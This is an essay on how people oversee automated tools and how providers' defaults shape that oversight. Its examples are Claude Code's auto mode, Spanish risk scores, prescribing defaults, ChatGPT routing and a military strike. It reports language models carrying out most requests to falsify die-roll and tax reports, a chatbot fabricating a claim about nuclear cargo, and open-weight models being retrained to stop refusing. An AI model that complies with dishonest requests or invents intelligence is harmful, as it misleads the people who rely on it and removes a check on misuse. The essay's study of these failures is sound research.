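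The 13.6% figure is best treated as rough. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and because they were paid to complete the study, they may have wanted to finish it. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also defending a commercial decision, since the article that reports auto mode's better result announces that auto mode will become the default. The article doesn't report how often the testers or the automatic check rejected *harmless* commands in the experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode is evidently not that strict in practice, since the software company Gusto found that it blocked something in only about 10% of sessions.

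Even with generous allowances, this is a very poor result for human review. The laboratory studies left open whether people are more or less alert to a tool's failures when those failures are rare. This result bears on that question, because the testers encountered one planted command in a whole session and about 86% of them approved it.

Anthropic also studied real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how far the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the flagged sessions are not a random sample. Users also chose their own mode, so they may have kept manual approval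 for their riskiest work.

### The change of default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In October, the company announced that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. People who had already set a different default kept it, though some got a one-time prompt to switch. When auto mode's check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

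After this change, much of the behaviour that had counted as altering the tool counted as using it as provided. In July, developers had to change a setting if they wanted the agent to run without their approving each step. In September, it ran that way by default. If the agent destroyed a database in both cases, the developers would have behaved almost identically, but in September the provider had chosen the setting and told customers that it was safer than checking for themselves. The provider ought therefore to bear more of the responsibility for whatever the check misses.

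Once a company has published an experiment in which about six in seven reviewers approved a clearly dangerous command, it can't easily claim to be surprised when a customer under the older arrangement does the same. Careful review also wasn't always a realistic alternative to auto mode. Gusto adopted auto mode because the number of prompts was pushing its engineers towards switching off the permission checks entirely.

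### Experienced users

People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the rate was over 40%. Manual approval was the default at the time, so these users had deliberately changed the setting.

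Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each action in advance and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. On that view, a rise in automatic approval doesn't mean people have given up on oversight.

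That is probably part of the explanation. But users who approve every step can reject a prompt instead of interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat once they stopped approving every step, even if nobody watched more closely. Interruptions also aren't all corrections. When Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 of them, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Others came from users who already had enough help. And people who reach 750 sessions within a few months probably trusted the tool from the start.

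Long jobs are also harder to supervise. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. For agents that businesses built themselves on Anthropic's models, Anthropic could see some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. It could not see any review that took place later, inside the customer's own systems.

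The company concludes that people can oversee agents well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. It sells autonomous agents, so this conclusion serves its commercial interest, but the later experiment gives the conclusion some support. When people in that experiment had to approve every action, they caught roughly one in seven dangerous commands.

### Risk scores in Spain

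Public services have used scoring tools for much longer. Police in most of Spain use VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form, a formula adds up the weighted answers, and the system assigns a risk level that determines what protection the woman gets. VioGén does not use machine learning, but it raises the same question of how people use a system's output.

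Officers keep the automatic level in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, infers that officers see the score as more than a recommendation and let it replace their own judgement. The 95% figure comes from a single study published in 2014, and the Interior Ministry has revised the form several times since. Eticas also restates it at one point as 95% of *officers*, which is a different claim because a few officers could make most of the changes.

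A more basic difficulty is that officers may raise the level but not lower it. An officer who thinks the score is too high has to leave it unchanged, and then counts as having accepted it. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the Interior Ministry's current rules for the system, keeps this restriction but also states that the final decision belongs to the officer, "ya sea en acuerdo o desacuerdo" (whether in agreement or disagreement). Officers may raise the level only in response to signs that the form doesn't cover, so an officer who simply thinks the formula gives too little weight to a death threat seems to have no grounds for raising the level.

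Officers also influence the score before they see it. Two police officers interviewed for *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a study by Valencian lawyers and statisticians, said that almost every question on the form calls for judgement. They must decide, for example, whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated, or whether a woman consented to sex or gave in because she feared another outburst. Officers can complete the form several times before they send the file to court. An officer who dislikes the result might therefore reconsider an answer instead of overriding the level, and the override rate would not include such cases.

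Catalonia's prisons use a different tool, RisCanvi, to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, break the terms of a temporary release, harm themselves or attack others. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reported that about 750 staff worked with it daily, and that about 100 of them were responsible for confirming or changing the result. Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan justice department, said that their decision matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". He told Pascual (2021), for the El País newspaper article *RisCanvi*, that staff changed the result in only 1% of cases.

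The 95% and 99% figures both rest on one official's word. Gemma Galdon Clavell, the head of Eticas, told Euronews (2024) that there was "no measurement and no inside data" on how staff handled the algorithm's suggestions. The difference between the two figures is therefore weak evidence for any conclusion.

Staff could also accept every score and still use their own judgement about what to do with it. Camps told AlgorithmWatch that an inmate with a low score may stay in prison and one with a high score may leave. A prison psychologist gave Pascual the example of a high-risk inmate who still gets temporary release, but for a shorter time or with an electronic tag.

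Sometimes the problem comes earlier, when staff don't run the tool as its rules require. Catalan News' *Mas d'Enric prison broke recidivism protocol for inmate who killed staff member* concerns a prisoner who lost a job in the prison kitchen after a fight, returned to it in January 2024 and killed a kitchen worker that March. Under the protocol, a first act of aggression in prison is a reason for a new assessment. Such a failure departs from use as provided, but a count of how often staff accept the score can't include it.

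### Judges, prison staff and doctors

Staff at other institutions depart from their tools' results much more often. According to a statement in the Canadian Parliament (openparliament.ca, 2023), inmates' final security levels matched their security scores in 75% of cases. For Black inmates, staff chose a lower level than the score in 16% of cases and a higher one in 9%. Under a rule like VioGén's, which only lets staff raise the level, Canadian staff who otherwise behaved the same way would appear to accept 91% of the scores for Black inmates.

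American judges have also proved hard to influence with risk scores. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Using more than a million criminal cases, Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Judges have far more independence than prison employees, and the law required them to consider the score but not to follow it.

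Doctors dismiss most of the warnings they get from some prescribing systems. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a research review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues found an override rate of about 53%. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides appropriate, so a high override rate does not prove that doctors are reckless.

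### Reading an acceptance rate

Martínez Garay reworks the results of an official study that followed 407 VioGén cases. Within three months, there were new complaints against the same man in 20 of them. An officer who could see the future and raised the level in exactly those 20 cases would have left the score alone in the other 387, an acceptance rate of 95.1%. An officer who raised 20 levels at random would have had the same acceptance rate, but on average would have picked out only one of the women who made a new complaint.

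The real officers also kept about 95% of scores, and nothing in that number reveals which of the two they resembled. The ideal rate isn't fixed either. After six months, there had been new complaints in 49 cases, so an officer with perfect foresight over that longer period would have kept only 88% of the scores. (New complaints are an imperfect measure in any case, since some women don't report a second attack and police protection may have prevented others.)

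Acceptance becomes more informative when the tool is often wrong. If an operator accepts a share *a* of a tool's outputs, and a share *r* of the outputs are right, then:

share of all cases in which the operator accepts a wrong output ≥ *a* − *r*

An operator who accepts 95% of a tool's outputs could be catching anywhere from none to all of its errors if the tool is right 95% of the time. If the tool is right only 75% of the time, an operator with the same acceptance rate accepts a wrong output in at least 20% of cases, and so lets through at least four-fifths of the errors.

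How often is RisCanvi right? Catalan government sources gave the newspaper Ara a success rate of 75% to 80%. AlgorithmWatch cites an official report from 2014, which found that the tool had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. That means it gave a medium or high score to 77% of those who reoffended and a low score to 57% of those who didn't. A later study of the same data calculated that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. (AlgorithmWatch and Pascual both describe the 77% as the share of medium- and high-risk inmates who reoffended, which can't be correct if 82% of those predictions were wrong.) Taken together, the figures imply that about 11% of inmates reoffended. For 1,000 inmates, the results would look roughly like this:

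| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high risk | 85 | 383 |
| Low risk | 25 | 507 |

The score matched what happened in 592 of the 1,000 cases. If staff kept 950 of the scores, they kept at least 358 of the 408 that turned out wrong. This is a harsh way to count, because a "medium" score isn't a firm prediction that someone will reoffend. But it shows that the high acceptance rate here means staff let most of the errors stand.

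Even this doesn't establish over-reliance unless staff could also tell which scores were wrong. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist in Barcelona who has studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people given the same 43 pieces of information predict about as well as the algorithm. If so, staff who overrode it more often might have introduced as many mistakes as they corrected.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines whether people override a tool more often when it is wrong. It studies a tool that scores calls to an American child-abuse hotline, where a technical fault had caused some scores to be miscalculated. The staff who screened the calls were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score misestimated the risk, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They evidently used other information about the family rather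 than relying on the score alone.

Claude Code users show weak signs of the same ability. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while ordinary users reject 3% of all prompts. The comparison is loose because the groups are different, but it suggests that reviewers sometimes react to danger. Few agencies publish equivalent numbers for their staff, although they could produce them by checking a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs.

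### Why the rates differ

False alarms explain part of the variation. A prescribing system that warns about every possible interaction encourages the kind of disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described. VioGén gives too many warnings as well. In the study of 407 cases, only about 9% of the women it placed at some level of risk made a new complaint within three months. But officers who suspect that a score is a false alarm can't lower it.

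Effort probably explains more. In each of these systems, one response is quicker than the other, and people usually give it.

| Decision | Easier response | How often people choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Command in Claude Code | Approve | 97% |
| Plan in Claude Code | Approve | 61% |
| VioGén risk level | Keep | 95% |
| RisCanvi risk level | Keep | 95% to 99% |
| Canadian prison security score | Keep | 75% |
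| Hospital drug alert | Dismiss | 49% to 96% |

Doctors who ignore alerts and police officers who keep the scores they are given may both be doing whatever lets them get on with their work. A doctor can usually dismiss an alert with a click or two, while heeding it may mean finding another drug. An officer needs a reason to change a score but can keep it without doing anything more. The plans are an exception, since users reject 39% of them even though approving one is easy. People will make the extra effort when they care about the result and have a view of their own.

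Time pressure makes the easier response more attractive. Eticas cites a report that Spanish officers relied more on the automatic levels when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. Raising a level also creates work for the police. When Eticas wrote, the rules required officers to reassess a medium-risk case every 30 days and a high-risk case within seven days.

Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that fear of blame gives Spanish officials another reason to follow the algorithm. An official who contradicts it must write a detailed justification for superiors, and if a released prisoner then commits a crime, the official takes the blame alone for having ignored an official calculation. An official who follows the algorithm to the same outcome can point to the protocol. Agreeing is therefore safer for an official's career,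 even when the official privately thinks the score is wrong.

Martínez Cristóbal draws on legal texts, audits and theories of bureaucracy and did not observe officials making decisions, so this account is plausible but does not measure an effect. It fits RisCanvi better than VioGén. One of the article's examples is an official who lowers an abuser's risk level shortly before a new attack, but VioGén's rules don't let officers lower the level it calculates. A VioGén officer afraid of blame would be safest raising the level in every doubtful case, since officers don't get into trouble for giving a woman too much protection. Officers seldom raise the level, which suggests that workload, or real agreement with the score, matters more than fear.

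A score can also gain authority as it moves through an institution. Police in the Basque Country have their own questionnaire for partner violence, which produces a score of up to 48 points. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that judges receive the result as evidence in every case and have to weigh it against their own view of the danger. According to *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2024), the authorities introduced the tool to make up for a shortage of human experts. The people best able to challenge the score may therefore be in short supply.

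This complicates the claim that a human makes the final decision. An agency that requires staff to give reasons only when they disagree with a tool strongly influences what they decide, as does a provider that makes approval a single keystroke. Galdon Clavell told Pascual that leaving each employee free to follow or ignore RisCanvi was a very serious problem, because some would always just validate the result, and called for clear instructions on when to rely on it. Such instructions might well increase agreement with the tool. But if a score then led to harm, it would be much clearer that the agency had chosen to rely on it, and much harder to blame the employee who followed instructions.

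## What happens when providers change the tool

Comparing how operators use a tool before and after a new version is the best available test of whether providers shape that use. The operators are the same people with the same training and workload, so if their behaviour changes when the design does, the design is probably the reason. It is hard to separate the effect of the design from the operators' habits using usage records alone.

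The main risk is that something else changed at the same time, such as a law or the public mood. Researchers deal with this by following a second group that kept the old version:

effect of the new design = change among operators who got it − change among operators who didn't

People use such comparisons to support three claims about design, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

- Design shifts what operators do on average.
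- Design gives operators intentions they would not otherwise have had.
- Design stops people who are determined to misuse the tool.

A provider could easily move the average without putting an idea into anyone's head or stopping a single criminal.

### Default quantities in prescribing software

When an American doctor orders an opioid painkiller on a computer, the software often fills in the number of tablets, which the doctor can change. Worried about addiction, several hospitals have lowered or removed the preset number. These hospitals chose the setting, so they were in the provider's position towards their doctors, even if another company had built the software.

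*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments in New York. Half of the sites got a default of 10 tablets, and the others kept their existing defaults, typically 30 tablets or a blank box. The researchers compared 21,331 new prescriptions from the six months before the change and the 18 months after it.

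| Share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the new default | 38.3% | 54.1% | +15.8 points |
| Sites with the old defaults | 28.4% | 36.0% | +7.6 points |

The two changes differ by 8.2 percentage points, or 7.6 after adjusting for differences between the sites, prescribers and patients. Prescriptions were getting smaller anyway, so looking only at the sites with the new default would have made its effect seem about twice as large as it was.

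Of every 100 prescriptions at those sites, then, roughly 46 would have been for 10 tablets or fewer without the default, 46 were for more than 10 despite it, and eight were for 10 or fewer because of it. Nobody can identify those eight, which complicates assigning blame, because a hospital can know that its default changes eight prescriptions in a hundred while every doctor sincerely believes they chose the number themselves.

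The effect on the average number of tablets is less certain. The adjusted estimate is a fall of 2.1 tablets per prescription, but the raw average fell more at sites that kept their old defaults (from 45.1 to 34.7) than at sites with the new default (from 32.2 to 25.3).

A second experiment comes closer to holding the operators constant. *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings* (Fernandez, 2020) describes how researchers at two Californian emergency departments changed the preset number of tablets at random every four weeks, for 20 weeks. The settings were 5, 10 and 15 tablets and a blank box that forced doctors to enter a number, and largely the same doctors worked under each. Across 4,320 prescriptions, doctors prescribed fewer tablets when the default was lower.

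Doctors might resist a lower default if they knew it was meant to influence them. Partly for this reason, most earlier studies changed the default without announcing it. Johnson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed*, describe a department that told its staff by email and at meetings before it cut the default from 20 tablets to 12. The average prescription still fell from 14 tablets to 12. The study had no comparison group, so some of that fall may have happened anyway. But it gives no sign that telling staff about the change cancels its effect, and a provider probably can't escape responsibility for a default just by telling operators that it exists.

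Old defaults may also keep influencing operators after a provider removes them. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) found that the average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4 after a Memphis hospital deleted a preset of 20 in 2018. Senior surgeons and emergency doctors at every level cut their prescriptions by about five tablets, but junior surgeons barely changed theirs. The senior surgeons treated similar patients, so patient need probably doesn't explain the difference. Lord and colleagues suspect that the juniors had learned the number from the software. If so, a provider that corrects a bad setting may still bear some responsibility for the habits that setting created. This study had no comparison group either.

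### The wider research on defaults

Defaults also influence choices outside prescribing. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons, with 73,675 participants in total, between people who had to opt in to something and people who had to opt out. The average effect was *d* = 0.68, meaning that the difference between the two groups' averages was about two-thirds of the typical spread within a group. When the choice was yes or no, preselecting an option raised the share of people who took it by about 27 percentage points.

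The effects of defaults varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices, possibly because people hold firmer views about the environment. They also worked better when people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

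Saving effort is the explanation that best fits the usage records, but it made no measurable difference in these experiments. Few of them varied how hard it was to opt out, though, and real providers vary this a great deal. Chile, for example, once let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite evidence that the people who design choices are often bad at predicting how strongly a default will work. This slightly weakens the case for blaming providers, because a company that picks a default can usually foresee the direction of its effect but may have little idea of the size until it runs a test. Companies that supply software over the internet can run such tests at little expense, so they have less excuse for not knowing than a small clinic does.

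Researchers are more likely to publish a study that worked, which could inflate the 27-point average. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and concluded that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature, but they warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

Later, stricter corrections cover a broader set of "nudges", changes to how a choice is presented, such as reminders, labels and defaults. Mertens and colleagues had estimated an average effect of 0.43 from more than 200 publications. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, which include defaults, their estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. The estimate for this group was 0.23 when they kept only the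 most precise result from each study, and they call the evidence on it undecided. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) were similarly sceptical about the whole set in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises these corrections because an average near zero can hide many real effects. The correction methods assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a centre near zero implies many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. But 91% of the published estimates are positive, and perhaps most nudges have small effects and a few have large ones. Even in the sceptics' models, the effects that go in the intended direction average between 0.26 and 0.44.

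That last point is weaker than it looks, because if effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the upper half always has a positive average. These numbers therefore mostly reflect how widely the effects vary. The point about variation is sound, though, and Data Colada, a blog about research methods, also argues that an average across such different interventions is meaningless. For example, knowing the average effect of nudges on cafeteria lunches doesn't help anyone decide whether a scan-reading tool's default caused an error.

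None of these reanalyses covers the 2019 collection, so its estimate has not been corrected, but it would be rash to expect a 27-point shift from any given AI setting. The New York trial is a better guide to how trained professionals behave at work. The prescribers in that trial had their own opinions about the right number of tablets, and the default still changed about one prescription in 13.

### Automatic routing in ChatGPT

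AI companies change their defaults for millions of people at once. Before August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, generally had to select one. That month, OpenAI launched a system that made some of these choices for them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, it combined a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them.

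Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published figures on how many users reached a reasoning model each day.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Under 1% | 7% |
| Subscribers to the Plus plan | 7% | 24% |

The programmer Willison (2025) noted that few people had used the old menu to switch to a reasoning model. Even among Plus subscribers, who were paying for better models, about 93% did not use one on a given day. It seems unlikely that all of them had compared the options and preferred the faster one.

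The router probably caused much of the increase, but no group of users kept the old version for comparison. Some of the increase may have come from people trying a newly released model. Paying users could still select the reasoning model themselves, so some of the 24% chose it deliberately. The figures also count anyone who used a reasoning model at least once in a day, even if it answered only one of their fifty messages. Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reports that Altman gave the figures while explaining an increase in each user's reasoning allowance, so any later growth would mix the effects of two changes.

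OpenAI partly reversed the experiment in December 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that the company stopped routing questions automatically for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, and gave them a fast model by default. If the daily share among free users then dropped back towards 1%, that would be much better evidence than the original rise, because publicity for a new model can't explain a fall on the day the router disappears. Altman's figures are from August, so they don't show whether this happened.

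Cost may not have been the only motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that most users did not want to wait for a slow answer, and notes that OpenAI had already added a button to cut the model's thinking short. Users who press that button are departing from the design, and if enough of them do, the provider may change the design to suit them. Tools and user behaviour therefore influence each other. Because providers often change a tool in response to behaviour that was already changing, simple before-and-after comparisons are less reliable.

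A free user's medical question that might have gone to the reasoning model in November would have gone to the fast model in January, unless the user knew to ask for another. The provider's decision caused this difference, as with the new default in Claude Code, and nobody did anything wrong by using the fast model.

### Delegation and cheating

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tool's design also affects how often people use it to cheat, a temptation absent from tablet counts and model choices. Participants privately watched ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning as many US cents as the number they reported. Reporting a six every time would earn 60 cents, compared with about 35 for honest reports. The sums are tiny, but Köbis and colleagues cite research in which behaviour in this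 task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four conditions.

| Condition | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
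| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants in the delegation conditions report the rolls themselves if they preferred. Honesty among those who delegated was almost the same as in the first study. About half delegated whichever method they were offered, though the researchers had expected more to do so when they could give vague instructions. So there is little sign that the dial attracted people looking for a way to cheat.

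Köbis and colleagues explain the results by the *moral cost* of cheating, the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the false report to the machine and can claim not to have known exactly what it would do.

The way the study counted honesty may exaggerate the contrast. The dial had seven positions, and presumably only the one at the accuracy end counted as fully honest. Someone who picked a position at random would look honest one time in seven, or 14%, which is close to the observed 15%. Someone choosing at random among the three data sets would look honest a third of the time. Some participants may therefore have been careless or unsure what the controls did. This can't be the whole explanation, because the main findings held when the researchers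 analysed the reported rolls instead of the three categories, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial. It also can't easily explain the drop from 95% to 75% among people who wrote out explicit rules.

The dial may have created the intention to cheat, or it may have released a motive that was already there. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, and most people at the dial would probably have reported honestly if they had done the reporting themselves. In that sense, the dial produced dishonesty that would not otherwise have occurred. But the moral-cost explanation assumes that people wanted the extra money all along and that the dial made them more comfortable taking it. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so the experiments can't settle what went on in people's minds.

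The distinction may matter less for responsibility than it seems. A provider that offers a control marked "maximize profit" can foresee that some operators will turn it up without asking how the machine will increase profit. The operator still chooses to turn it up, so they share responsibility.

### Agents that carry out dishonest requests

Most people now give AI tools instructions in ordinary language, and the findings on intentions are milder for such instructions. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions telling both a human and a machine how to report die rolls. By the writers' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, close to the rate with explicit rules, though independent readers put the figure at 40%. The writers did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants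 asked machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for humans.

The difference in compliance was much larger. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act on the die-roll instructions and paid them for compliance. Across the two experiments, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, and often reported honestly instead, even though it cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. An employee asked to falsify a record may object, and a tool that complies removes that check even if the operator's intentions are the same.

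The researchers then added warnings to see whether the models would refuse. They tried a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting the die was dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting it. They put each warning either in the model's background instructions, which a provider or business customer normally controls, or at the end of the participant's message. Warnings generally reduced cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The outright ban at the end of the message worked best but is the least practical, because someone would have to write a separate ban for every task a dishonest user might think of.

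The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, and current ones may behave differently. The experiment also provides little evidence about determined cheats. The researchers added the warnings to instructions that participants had already written, so participants could not reword a refused request or switch to another model.

Some people look for a dishonest tool when they get the chance. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing how each had reported past rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. This is worrying for any provider relying on its own restrictions, because operators who can compare products may choose one without them.

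### Restrictions and determined misuse

In early 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI restricted the image tools in its chatbot, Grok, after people had used them to make sexualised pictures of real women from ordinary photographs. Before the restrictions, users needed only a photograph and a one-sentence prompt. They didn't have to alter the software or learn a new skill, and many of them would probably never have looked for a specialised program.

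A restriction should deter people like that, and a fall in the number of such images from Grok would be good evidence that the earlier design had encouraged them. It would be much weaker evidence about the people most intent on making the images, because some of them could move to another service or to a model on their own computer, which would look like success in a count of Grok's output.

*Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question* (Lazzaro, 2025) makes a related argument about friction, the effort and skill a task demands. People had used the video tool Runway to insert cartoon characters into footage of mass shootings so that the clips would get past social media filters. They could have done this with conventional editing software, but that takes money and practice. In the other case, a man consulted ChatGPT before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. The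 information it gave him was available elsewhere online, and OpenAI said the chatbot had also warned him against harmful or illegal activities. Friction might well have put off some of the video makers, but a slower search seems less likely to have stopped the bomber.

Operators can also remove a model's restrictions altogether if it is *open-weight*, meaning that its provider has published the numbers that determine its behaviour for anyone to download. Someone with moderate technical skill can train such a model further until it stops refusing requests, then share the result with people who have no technical skill. This is the fullest departure from use as provided, because the operator has changed the tool itself. It isn't always harmful, since security researchers need models that will discuss attacks, and novelists may want one that will write a violent scene.

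The share of operators who do this is unknown and would be hard to measure well, because the modified models run on private computers that send no records to the original provider. Download counts are a poor substitute. One enthusiast may download 20 versions and use none of them, while a company may serve thousands of customers from a single download. The counts also don't show what the models are used for. Still, a provider deciding whether to publish its weights can foresee that some operators may do this, even if it can't predict how many.

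The share of deliberate abuse that comes from a few people matters just as much. Suppose 990 people misuse a tool once each and ten people misuse it 500 times each. A new restriction that stops nine in ten of the first group but only one of the ten persistent abusers would stop about 89% of the people but prevent only about 23% of the misuse.

| | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who misuse the tool | 1,000 | 108 | 89% |
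| Acts of misuse | 5,990 | 4,599 | 23% |

A provider could truthfully announce that the number of people misusing its tool had fallen by 89%, even if most of the harmful requests continued because they came from the few most active abusers. The 89% figure is invented, and real abuse may be less concentrated. Companies that run models on their own servers could show how concentrated it is by publishing the share of harmful requests that comes from their most active abusers.

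A milder version of the same pattern appears among ordinary professionals. After the emergency department studied by Johnson and colleagues lowered its default to 12 tablets, nurse practitioners still averaged about 14, largely because a few of them kept prescribing far more than the default. Those few weren't abusing anything and may have had good reasons. But the new default had little effect on them, though it changed what most of their colleagues prescribed, and a hospital that wanted to change their prescribing would have had to speak to them individually.

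## Case reports from war and policing

Unlike counts of overrides and changed settings, case reports describe how individual decisions were made. They include official inquiries, court files and journalists' reconstructions, and a good one puts events in order and establishes what each person knew at the time. That matters for blame, because an officer who dismissed a warning is in a very different position from one who never received it, even if both approved the same mistake.

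Case reports can't show how common a behaviour is, because investigators study disasters and not the many occasions when an officer approved a correct recommendation. Near misses rarely become public either, but *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) mentions one. A chatbot used by an American special operations analyst made up a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts, and US forces nearly boarded the ship.

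Hindsight can also make a warning seem clearer than it was. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 targets on a list carry a warning about old intelligence, and that one of those 600 is actually a school. Before the strike, the school's warning looks exactly like the other 599. Afterwards, it seems that no sensible person could have ignored it. The officer who ignored it may still have been badly wrong, since the right response may have been to check all 600 targets or postpone the attack, but that is a different mistake from overlooking a clear sign that the building was a school.

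### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported that they were Tomahawks. The United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

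Reports of the death toll differ. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), but *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Keaten, 2026) gives the state media figure as 168 people in total, most of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 156 dead, including 120 children, and Torpey reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. A UN-backed fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day. It appears to place 22 of them in another city, Lamerd, which would leave 156 for Minab and match O'Connor's total.

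The school was once inside the perimeter of a naval base belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis described in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). By 2018, the images also showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) describes a picture from December 2025 in which people are visible in front of the building.

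American databases continued to list the site as military. In 2019, an analyst recorded the changes in a tool that had no link to the official target database, so the people who later planned the strike never saw the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that the main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

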